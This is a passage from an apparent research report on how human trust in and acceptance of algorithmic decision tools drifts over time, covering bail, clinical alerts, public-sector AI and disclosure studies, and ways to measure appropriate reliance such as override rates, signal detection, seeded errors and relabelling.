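*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on this reaction, five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same facts.

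Three groups of participants practiced on 15 applicants, learning the true result after each one. One group saw only the model's forecasts, another made its own, and a third did both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten more applicants. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

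People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even though it beat the human forecasters in every study. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts across the five studies, 610 (83%) saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who had seen only their own forecasts, which were worse, did not lose a significant amount of confidence in themselves.

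Pride in one's own judgment explains only part of this. In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. The effect also varied in strength. In a study on airline passenger numbers, people who had seen the model outperform human forecasts were not significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. A repeat with 1,036 participants did find a significant difference.

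These participants were right to lose some confidence in the model, which missed an applicant's true percentile by about 23 points on average, but they mistakenly preferred a forecaster who missed by about 27. The mistake cost them little, since the model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38. Dietvorst and colleagues compared different people within a single session, so the studies don't show how long the aversion lasts. In Lee and Moray's model, trust recovers over later trials, but someone who stops using a tool no longer sees it succeed, so their trust may not recover.

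How far one error should lower trust depends on how much the user already knew about the tool's accuracy. Suppose a caseworker thinks the tool is either 90% or 70% accurate, and considers the two equally likely. If the first score she checks is wrong, the odds become three to one in favour of 70%. But if she had first checked 20 scores and found them all correct, the odds would have been about 150 to 1 in favour of 90%, and one error would only cut them to about 50 to 1. A caseworker who has accepted a year of scores without reading the files is like the one who has checked nothing. She may have come to trust the tool, but she has little evidence to set against the first error she finds, so a sharp loss of trust may be reasonable.

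Letting people adjust an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to it. In follow-up experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020), people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then received an estimate that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their guess. The advice was the same in both cases. Participants moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

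The two findings are compatible because these participants never learned whether the advice was right. People may expect a lot from an algorithm until they see it fail, as Jones and colleagues also found with chatbots. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

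Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, reviewed 163 studies to find out when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a human. Both conditions are beliefs about the task, so they can change while the model stays the same. A caseworker might at first think a formula can sort cases by urgency, then meet three families whose circumstances fit no category. However, the review compared different decisions and did not follow people as they changed their minds.

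### Kentucky's judges

The longest record of falling acceptance in a real institution comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and reported whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial as low, moderate or high. The judge decided within a few minutes whether to require money for release.

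In June 2011 a new law made the assessment a mandatory part of the decision and recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018) studied what followed in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

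#### What caused the rise

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk rating. The rating formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013, so judges had the same predictions before and after the June 2011 law. The recommendation applied only to scores below 14 on a 24-point scale. Albright compared cases below that line with cases above it, before and after the law, and found that the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half.

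The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk. Albright suggests that it gave them reputational cover. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended release. This resembles Niu's argument about blame, but here the data fit that explanation better than the main alternative, that recommendations work by informing people. The rise is not legitimacy drift, because the law changed what the judges received.

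#### What caused the fall

The fall is harder to explain. Stevenson attributes it to judges returning to old habits. This was easy to do, because a judge could override the recommendation just by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges in both Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations that came with risk tools.

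The recommendation may also have come to protect judges less from blame. Judges could learn only over time whether the public would blame the legislature when a released defendant was arrested again. Albright found that judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, perhaps because they expected less protection from it. That pattern fits an explanation based on blame, but Albright's data end in 2013 and cannot show whether the protection weakened later. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) describes institutional tensions that shape how judges use risk scores. A judge under pressure from prosecutors, a crowded jail and the local press could follow a score less often without changing her opinion of it.

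A more basic problem is that Kentucky replaced its checklist with another risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in July 2013. The decline in compliance measured up to 2016 therefore spans two tools, and some of it may be a response to the new one. New judges and a different mix of cases could also have contributed. Kentucky shows that compliance with an advisory tool can fade within five years, but it is not a clear example of trust falling while the tool stays the same.

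#### Whether the judges were right

Stevenson's results partly support the judges. The law produced only a small increase in releases, while missed court dates and crime before trial both rose. A judge who noticed this had a reason to become stricter. But any policy that releases more people will probably lead to some more crime, and the legislature wanted fewer people in jail. The results alone cannot settle whether the additional releases justified the increases in crime and missed court dates.

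A judge could reject the recommendation without distrusting the score. For example, a judge could agree that a defendant with 12 points was a moderate risk but disagree with the legislature about how much risk to accept. Before the law took effect, judges granted lenient bail in 32% of cases, while the new recommendation covered 90%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, rather than 14, would have matched existing practice.

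### Alerts that clinicians stop heeding

In hospitals, frequent warnings can wear down clinicians' attention, which clinicians call alert fatigue, and acceptance of the warnings can fall as a result. Prescribing software alerts doctors to allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly. In the studies reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

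Suppose a drug-interaction rule produces 100 alerts and five of them matter. At 30 seconds each, a doctor spends 50 minutes reading them all, or ten minutes for every useful warning. Once she learns the rate, she has good reason to skim, and her lower opinion of the rule is accurate. But by skimming, she risks dismissing the five that matter. Dismissing an alert is not always an error, since the patient may have taken the two drugs together safely for years.

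Studies disagree about whether alert fatigue grows with time. *Evaluating Alert Fatigue over Time to EHR-Based Clinical Trial Alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as software told them which patients might qualify for a clinical trial. The physicians' response rate fell steadily, though it was still between 30% and 40% at the end. This is unusually direct evidence of downward drift, because the study tracked responses to the same alert over time. But the result may not apply to warnings about allergies, which are harder to put off than an invitation to recruit a patient for research.

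Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians and found no sign that they became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. But the likelihood of acceptance dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in a visit, and clinicians were also less likely to accept alerts when more of them were repeats for the same patient.

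Doctors can give less attention to a useful rule, even though the rule hasn't changed, because the hospital has added ten useless ones around it. Whether this is legitimacy drift depends on whether "the system" means the single rule or everything on the doctor's screen. The answer affects how the hospital should fix the problem. Removing the useless rules will probably do more good than retraining doctors to respect the useful one.

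### A scandal elsewhere or a legal ruling

People can lose faith in a system that has made no new error. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes in the Australian state of New South Wales. In 2018 the agency introduced an AI tool to identify vulnerable people before taking money from their bank accounts. The tool compared each debtor with people already known to be vulnerable, and a caseworker contacted anyone it flagged to discuss alternatives to payment.

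Revenue NSW introduced the tool when people distrusted government automation, partly because the federal Robodebt scheme had issued incorrect debt notices. A different agency ran Robodebt for a different purpose, and its errors were not evidence of how well Revenue NSW's tool recognised vulnerable people. They were still relevant to whether Australian governments could supervise automated debt collection, so some extra suspicion was reasonable. Rejecting the tool because both systems dealt with debt would have been a mistake, since Revenue NSW's tool was meant to protect debtors.

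Revenue NSW had also earned some distrust by earlier automating the seizure of money from debtors' accounts without considering whether the debtors were vulnerable. The state Ombudsman concluded that the agency had the legal power to take the money but could not lawfully automate the use of that power entirely, because the law required human judgment. A finding like this lowers trust in a process even if the software works as designed. That drop in trust is a justified correction, because the process lacked normative legitimacy even before the finding.

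A change of leadership could have the same effect. If a new housing director tells staff that she considers the score a guess, they may stop following it that day. She may have the authority to decide how they use the score, even though her opinion is not evidence about its accuracy.

Despite the distrust, the tool at Revenue NSW became widely accepted, and the state government later cited it as an example of trustworthy AI. Smith and colleagues attribute its acceptance partly to human discretion and openness. They chose the case because it had gone well, and relied on interviews and documents rather than repeated measurements of trust. The case shows that a system can become accepted despite a scandal over a similar one elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much the scandal reduced acceptance.

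### Disclosing that AI was used

Readers may also think less of work when they learn that AI helped to produce it, even if the work is the same. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In one experiment, which Glessmer (2025) describes, students trusted a teacher about 16% less if the teacher admitted using AI to grade a test than if the teacher credited a teaching assistant or said nothing.

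Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the wording was softened or disclosure was compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. An employee who keeps quiet about using AI therefore avoids the small loss from disclosure but risks a larger one if found out.

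#### Legitimacy as the link

Schilke and Reimann asked participants how much they trusted a person and how legitimate they found the person's conduct. Disclosing AI use lowered both, and perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for the loss of trust. On this account, people trust a teacher less because they think "that is not how a teacher should grade". The experimenters assigned disclosure at random, so it clearly lowered trust. But they only measured legitimacy, so its role is less certain. People may instead distrust the teacher first and then judge the teacher's methods improper.

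In a later study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann divided legitimacy into Suchman's three types. They measured cognitive legitimacy by whether the way of working seemed typical, pragmatic legitimacy by whether the person seemed committed to the job, and moral legitimacy by whether the work seemed authentic, meaning that it reflected the person's own judgment. People raised all three concerns in written interviews. In a vignette experiment, disclosing AI use lowered perceived typicality, commitment and authenticity in sequence, and trust fell as a result. A replication found the same pattern.

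As AI becomes common, using it will probably seem more typical, so the part of the penalty that comes from its seeming unusual should shrink. A reader may still suspect that a colleague who used AI made less effort or used no judgment of her own. According to the University of Arizona, it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. The experiments show how revealing AI use could make trust drift down, but they compared groups at one moment and did not track trust over time. They also mostly concern trust in the person who used AI rather than in the output.

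Trusting work less because its writer disclosed using AI is a mistake if the reader already knows the work is good. Otherwise, the disclosure can be useful evidence. If the housing caseworker had written that a text assistant supplied the claim about the applicant's sister, her colleague would probably have trusted the note less, and rightly so, because she had not read the letter.

### When staff and the public move apart

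Trust can rise among staff while it falls among the people they make decisions about. A caseworker who sees hundreds of applications may think a score sorts them well enough, but an applicant sees only her own and expects somebody to consider her circumstances. Qin and colleagues' findings suggest that the caseworker will be more favourable to the tool even if both think it equally accurate. Staff also save time by using it, while applicants are harmed by a wrong refusal.

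As Revenue NSW came to rely far more on its earlier automation, the people subject to it accepted it less. In 2010 the agency issued 6,905 orders to take money from bank accounts, and in 2018 it issued 1.6 million. Only 2% of these orders collected anything, and complaints surged. But the agency replaced a manual process with an automated one during this period, and the figures do not show what its employees thought.

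Large surveys show a similar gap between use and trust. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries where researchers had asked some of the same questions in 2022, the share who considered AI systems trustworthy had since fallen from 63% to 56%, and the share worried about AI had risen from 49% to 62%. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.

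Use of AI tools can rise while trust in them falls, within the same group. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. The share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46% over the same period. These developers may be more careful because they have learned where the tools fail, or they may be using tools they dislike because their employers expect it.

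None of these surveys can isolate legitimacy drift, because the systems changed between rounds. Gillespie and colleagues' first survey predates ChatGPT, so many respondents had a different technology in mind than later respondents did. The developers' tools also changed within the year. When a question asks about "AI" in general, each person decides which system it means, so a steady level of trust could hide a rise for one system and a fall for another.

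## Measuring acceptance against correctness

An office can track how often its staff follow a tool by calculating the override rate, the share of recommendations that they reject or change. Suppose the housing tool makes 1,000 recommendations a month to approve or refuse support, and the override rate falls from 10.5% to 2.9% over a year. The rate would fall whether the caseworkers had learned to recognise when the tool is right or had stopped reading the files.

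### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate counts every rejected recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how much difference this can make. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, 100% of their decisions will be correct if they override only its mistakes, but only 33.3% will be correct if they override only correct recommendations.

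The range of possible accuracy is narrower when people accept nearly everything, but the office could still do better or worse than the tool alone. The housing tool is right 900 times in 1,000, and an override rate of 2.9% means that caseworkers rejected 29 of those recommendations. The office got 92.9% of its decisions right if all 29 were wrong and 87.1% if all 29 were right, compared with 90% if it had accepted everything.

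*The AI Measurement Gap Nobody Talks About*, a trade article from Insurance Thought Leadership, recommends monitoring override rates as a governance signal. This is a sensible way to spot possible problems, because the office already has the data and a sharp fall needs an explanation. Setting a target for the rate would be a mistake, since staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

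### Separating right outputs from wrong ones

Let *p* be the tool's accuracy, *a_r* the share of right outputs that staff accept, and *a_w* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Total acceptance is

*p* · *a_r* + (1 − *p*) · *a_w*

and the override rate is whatever remains. Suppose that in month 1 the caseworkers reject 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones. Total acceptance is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 89.5%. In month 12 they reject only 20 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones, so acceptance is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 97.1%. The number of errors they accept has doubled from 40 to 80, although the tool makes as many errors as before. (This assumes that the vendor has not changed the model unannounced, which the office has to check separately.)

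Caseworkers who had learned when to trust the tool would accept more of its correct outputs without accepting more of its incorrect ones.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 12 with justified learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected (of 900) | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| *a_r* | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| *a_w* | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Total acceptance | 89.5% | 97.1% | 93.1% |
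| Errors accepted | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Acceptance rises in both versions of month 12, so a manager who saw only the totals couldn't tell which version had happened.

The accuracy of the office's final decisions would not reveal the problem either. If rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, and rejecting a right one leads to the wrong decision, the office makes 915 right decisions in month 1 and 911 in month 12. But 45 of the 85 mistakes in month 1 come from overriding a right recommendation, while 80 of the 89 in month 12 come from accepting a wrong one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring only accuracy or only reliance gives an incomplete picture.

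If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the office is hardly worse off. But suppose a manager reviews every override and corrects some of the bad ones, while nobody reviews the recommendations that caseworkers accept. If an accepted error then does four times as much harm as a mistaken override, total harm rises by 60%, from 205 units to 329.

A person can have a high *a_w* without being careless. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that if an AI is more accurate than a person and its errors follow no pattern she could detect, she gets the best results by accepting everything. Her *a_w* would then be 100%. This does not excuse the housing caseworkers, because they caught 60 errors in month 1.

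*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which acceptance of right and wrong advice rose together. The 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. When the assessments agreed, participants who could see this followed the advice more often than those who could not, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement was not evidence of correctness, because the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

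This result shows that a reassuring cue can raise acceptance without helping people find errors. It is not an example of legitimacy drift, because the two groups saw different displays, but a year without complaints could reassure a housing office in the same way.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may accept more errors because she has become worse at recognising them, or because she now wants stronger evidence before rejecting an output. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to separate these causes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who oversee AI.

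Imagine that every recommendation makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong ones usually make her more suspicious than right ones, but the two overlap. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion that each kind arouses, in standard deviations. Her criterion, *c*, is how suspicious she has to be before she rejects a recommendation, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. (This *c* is not the share of files she checks, which had the same letter in the feedback loop.)

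Rejecting a wrong output counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one as a false alarm. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In month 1, *H* is 60% and *F* is 5%, so z is 0.253 and −1.645. Sensitivity is about 1.90 and the criterion about 0.70. In month 12, *H* is 20% and *F* is 1%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.48 and a criterion of about 1.58.

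The caseworkers now distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones less well, and they need to be much more suspicious before they reject one. The change in criterion accounts for most of the missed errors. They would have caught about 52 of the 100 errors if their sensitivity alone had fallen, but only about 26 if their criterion alone had risen.

A positive *c* means a tendency to accept advice here but a tendency to reject it in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), so anyone comparing results has to check which outcome counts as the hit.

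*d′* could have fallen without anyone losing skill. Suppose the caseworkers judged files exactly as well in month 12 as in month 1 but opened only a third of them and accepted the rest. They would reject 20 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, which would give a *d′* of about 1.29. To tell whether staff are judging files less well or opening fewer of them, the office also needs to know which files they opened.

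### Finding the errors that nobody caught

Calculating *a_w* is hard because the office does not know which of the recommendations it accepted were wrong. One solution is independent relabelling, in which a second person decides a sample of cases again. She must not see the tool's recommendation or the first decision, or she may follow them too.

At an error rate of 10%, the office would have to relabel about 500 randomly chosen cases to find 50 errors. It can save work by relabelling all the rejected recommendations, since there are few, and only a sample of the accepted ones. In month 12, a sample of 300 accepted recommendations would contain about 25 errors. Scaling this up to all 971 accepted recommendations gives the total of 80 errors.

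The second person will make mistakes too. If she relabelled all 971 accepted recommendations and wrongly marked 2% of the correct ones as errors, she would add about 18 false errors to the count. Some cases have no clear answer, because careful people can disagree about how urgently a family needs help. Having two people relabel each case would show how often they disagree.

### Seeded errors

The office could also place recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many its staff catch. Airport security tests screeners this way by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Because the office knows which recommendations it planted, it does not have to search hundreds of files for errors.

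Suppose the caseworkers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors in month 1 and 10 of 50 in month 12. Their catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, but 50 errors are a small sample. The Wilson interval, a margin of error suited to small samples, gives a 95% range of about 46–72% for month 1 and 11–33% for month 12. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If each month had only 10 seeded errors, and the caseworkers caught six and then two, the ranges would be about 31–83% and 6–51%. These overlap, so the office could be much less sure that the drop was real.

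Even 50 errors may provide less evidence than these ranges imply. The calculation treats each seeded error as a separate test, but if three caseworkers review all of them, one careless person could account for a third of the results. In very small samples, staff are also more likely to catch none or all of the errors, and *d′* cannot be calculated in either case. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does for a different task.

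#### Making the test fair

Seeded errors measure only how well staff catch the kinds of error people thought to invent. A refusal that contradicts the first page of the file is easier to spot than one contradicted only by a letter on page 30. The office could base its seeded errors on mistakes the tool has made, then divide them at random between the two months so that both tests are equally hard.

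A seeded error can hurt someone if a caseworker accepts it and the office acts on it. The office can prevent this by using invented applicants or by holding back every seeded decision before a letter goes out. Reading 50 invented applications a month at 20 minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, which delays work on real applications.

Researchers can test people without warning and explain afterwards, but caseworkers have to go on working for the managers who deceived them. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that the office seeds errors, without saying when or where. Managers should also agree not to punish individuals for their results. Otherwise caseworkers will have a reason to reject anything doubtful, and their mistaken overrides will harm applicants.

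Staff who know about the test may read more carefully, so it may overstate the share of errors they catch in ordinary months. Adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 real recommendations also raises the error rate from 10% to about 14%, and people find errors more easily when errors are more common. Comparing the results with relabelled cases from months without seeding would show how large these effects are. If the test does make staff more careful, the office may want to keep it for that reason, even though it then measures their usual work less accurately.

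### When people answer before seeing the advice

A person who accepts a correct recommendation may have learned something from it or may have already thought the same. Recording her answer before she sees the recommendation shows whether it changed her mind.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a caseworker first rates an applicant's need at 40, sees a score of 80 and settles on 60, the weight of advice is 20/40, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the score and 1 if she adopted it. Logg and colleagues used this measure in their photograph experiment.

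*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction for yes-or-no decisions as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her answer to match the system's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that both measures describe how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should. If the applicant's need was really 50, the caseworker would have done better to move a quarter of the way.

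Schemmer and colleagues designed two measures for this purpose. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's.

Suppose a caseworker was initially wrong and the tool right in 40 cases, and she switched to the tool's answer in 30 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 75%. In ten other cases she was initially right and the tool wrong, and she kept her answer in six, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. If the figures a year later were 90% and 20%, she would be accepting good advice more often and giving up her own right answers more often.

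Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake before and after seeing an AI's answer. For half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without this explanation and 38.87% with it. Relative self-reliance was 71.87% without it and 69.45% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

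The researchers concluded that explanations had done more than make people follow the AI indiscriminately, but the data are less clear. Judging by the reported test statistics, the margin of error on the small fall in self-reliance includes a fall of about 10 points, which would be as large as the gain. The researchers also chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants knew nothing specific about its performance, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how people treat a tool they know is right nine times in ten.

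The two groups reported almost identical trust in the AI, averaging 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. A trust survey would therefore have missed the change in what people did.

These measures are hard to use in an office where trust has already drifted. The housing caseworker now looks at the score before she reads the file, so there is no first answer to record. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which compares people's results with the best possible combination of human and AI, also assumes that researchers know what the person would have predicted alone. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real workplaces never collect this information, and a person who has committed to a first answer may cling to it.

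The office could hide the score in one case in 20 until the caseworker has entered her own decision. This would provide the missing record of what caseworkers decide without the score. But people who decide before seeing a score tend to over-rely on it less, so the sampled cases would not be typical of the rest.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate. Ten used relative AI reliance, while eight used the agreement fraction, which is just total acceptance. Participants were novices in 20 of the studies, and the review found little work on how reliance develops over time. The measures are well defined, but researchers have rarely used them on experienced staff over the months in which drift would occur.

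### Time, opened files and appeals

Most software can record how long a reviewer spent on a case and which documents she opened. A time too short to read the file can prove that she did not review the case. Insurance Thought Leadership, citing a 2023 ProPublica investigation, reports that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent 1.2 seconds per case on claims that an algorithm had marked for denial. They signed rejections in bulk without opening patients' files.

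Longer review times are harder to interpret. A caseworker whose average falls from 20 minutes to 12 may be skimming, or she may have learned where to find the important pages. A file may also stay open for 20 minutes while the caseworker is away from her desk.

A record of which files staff opened helps explain a fall in *d′*, because it shows whether they caught fewer errors in the files they read or read fewer files. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice reported relying on the AI less. This is a correlation, so it is unclear whether checking the evidence makes people sceptical or sceptical people check more. The study also found that people's reported reliance was only moderately correlated with how often they followed the AI, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

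Appeals can uncover errors that staff missed, but they rarely reveal wrong approvals, because applicants seldom appeal against decisions in their favour. A rising share of successful appeals is worth investigating. The MiDAS cases showed that a low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right, and it is even weaker if the office has recently made appealing harder.

### Whether people accept decisions they dislike

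Comparing acceptance with correctness shows how well people rely on a tool, but the office has to ask them whether they think the tool is entitled to settle the question.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, adapted questions that political scientists use to study courts. They showed American Facebook users four decisions to remove a post or leave it up, and attributed each one to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, covering:

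- satisfaction with how the process handled the decision
- whether people can trust the process
- whether it can be fair and impartial
- whether Facebook should keep using it
- whether it should be the authority that makes such decisions

The answers from the 93 participants in the analysis were consistent enough (Cronbach's alpha 0.92) to add into a single score. Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms on a scale with a range of 20 points. Participants' agreement with the decision mattered much more, as moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points.

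One of the five statements concerned satisfaction with the decision, which could have exaggerated the effect of agreement, but Pan and colleagues also analysed each statement separately and found results consistent with the combined score. A more serious limit is that the participants were bystanders, none of whom had lost a post of their own. They learned only at the end that the decisions and processes were not real.

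The last statement on the list is the most useful for measuring drift, because more people can come to agree that a tool should be the authority while its accuracy, and their opinion of its accuracy, stay the same. That would be a direct sign of the function shift from advice to decision. A question about fairness cannot replace this statement, as participants' other answers show. When Pan and colleagues asked them to compare the four processes, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% chose it as the least trustworthy.

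People judge a process strongly by its results, so a survey has to account for the results they received. Suppose applicants who received support rate the housing office at 19 points on average, and those it refused rate it at 12. If the share of refusals rises from 20% to 30%, the overall average falls from 17.6 to 16.9, although neither group has changed its opinion. The office should therefore track the two groups separately.

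Refused applicants' scores are the better test of legitimacy. Political scientists call the goodwill that leads people to accept decisions they oppose "diffuse support". Pan and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's ruling in Bush v. Gore, which settled the disputed presidential election of 2000. Compliance was swift, and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. If refused applicants increasingly say that the office was entitled to refuse them, and the reasons and appeals it offers have stayed the same, its decisions have gained legitimacy in their eyes. A fall in appeals alone would not show this, because people also stop appealing when they are tired or expect to lose.

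New trust scales need testing before an office relies on them. Insurance Thought Leadership proposes a "Triadic Trust Scale" to measure whether people and institutions trust an AI too much or too little, but gives no data on whether it works. Without that data, a high score might reflect overreliance or only the respondent's good mood.

### Tools that track trust during use

Some researchers are building systems that estimate a user's trust during a task and respond to it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that offers supporting explanations when trust is low. The hypothesis was that users would reject good advice less often without an equal increase in how often they accepted bad advice. This is a useful standard because a system that only had to raise trust could succeed by being persuasive.

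Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares two scores between 0 and 1 at every step. The first estimates how much the user trusts the system, based mainly on whether she accepts each answer and partly on her own ratings. The second estimates how much trust the system deserves. If the first score is higher than the second by more than a small threshold, the chatbot records over-trust and warns her to check the output. If it is lower by more than the threshold, the chatbot records under-trust and encourages her to rely on the system.

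Fifteen people used the system for hiring, financial or legal tasks, five for each kind, over 144 recorded steps. An observer secretly inserted faults into some of the answers. In 16 of 25 cases, the estimate of the user's trust did not change. Some participants probably failed to notice the faults. But acceptance makes up about 85% of the estimate, so it would also have barely moved if a participant noticed a fault, lowered her ratings a little and accepted the answer anyway. In this report's terms, the estimate combines trust with reliance and cannot show one changing without the other.

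The estimate of the system's trustworthiness has bigger problems. It started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. The chatbot therefore recorded under-trust in all 15 sessions before anyone had used it. The estimate then changed only when the observer entered a judgment about an answer, and these judgments did not measure the quality of the output. A participant's fall in trust looked like a mistake if she had spotted a fault that the observer had not recorded, and a poor answer counted against the system even when her own confusing request had caused it.

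The warnings had little visible effect. The user's estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where a warning appeared on its own. Participants could see the trust estimates on the screen throughout, which may have influenced their ratings.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including the main one, that a gap between the two numbers does not show which side caused it. They suggest having people choose between options whose quality the researchers already know, so that a worse choice can be attributed to the person's judgment. They could not do this in their own study because they had kept the tasks so simple that nearly every answer was adequate unless the observer had put a fault in it.

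## Telling a change in people from a change in the system

Users may accept more of a system's outputs because an unannounced update improved them, so anyone who attributes the increase to legitimacy drift has to show that the system stayed the same. An unchanged product name is weak evidence of that, especially if the vendor rents the underlying model from a larger provider.

### What can change behind a constant name

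A model's answers depend on more than its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users got worse results because of three changes that didn't alter the weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 to make responses faster, and on March 26 it released a buggy caching change. On April 16 it added an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic says hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes. It had fixed all three problems by April 20.

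Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) attributes this partly to staff using different builds from the public, and to a test suite too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. An office that has only an override rate would find it much harder to tell whether the system or its users had changed. Detailed logs make this easier. Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, although Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report.

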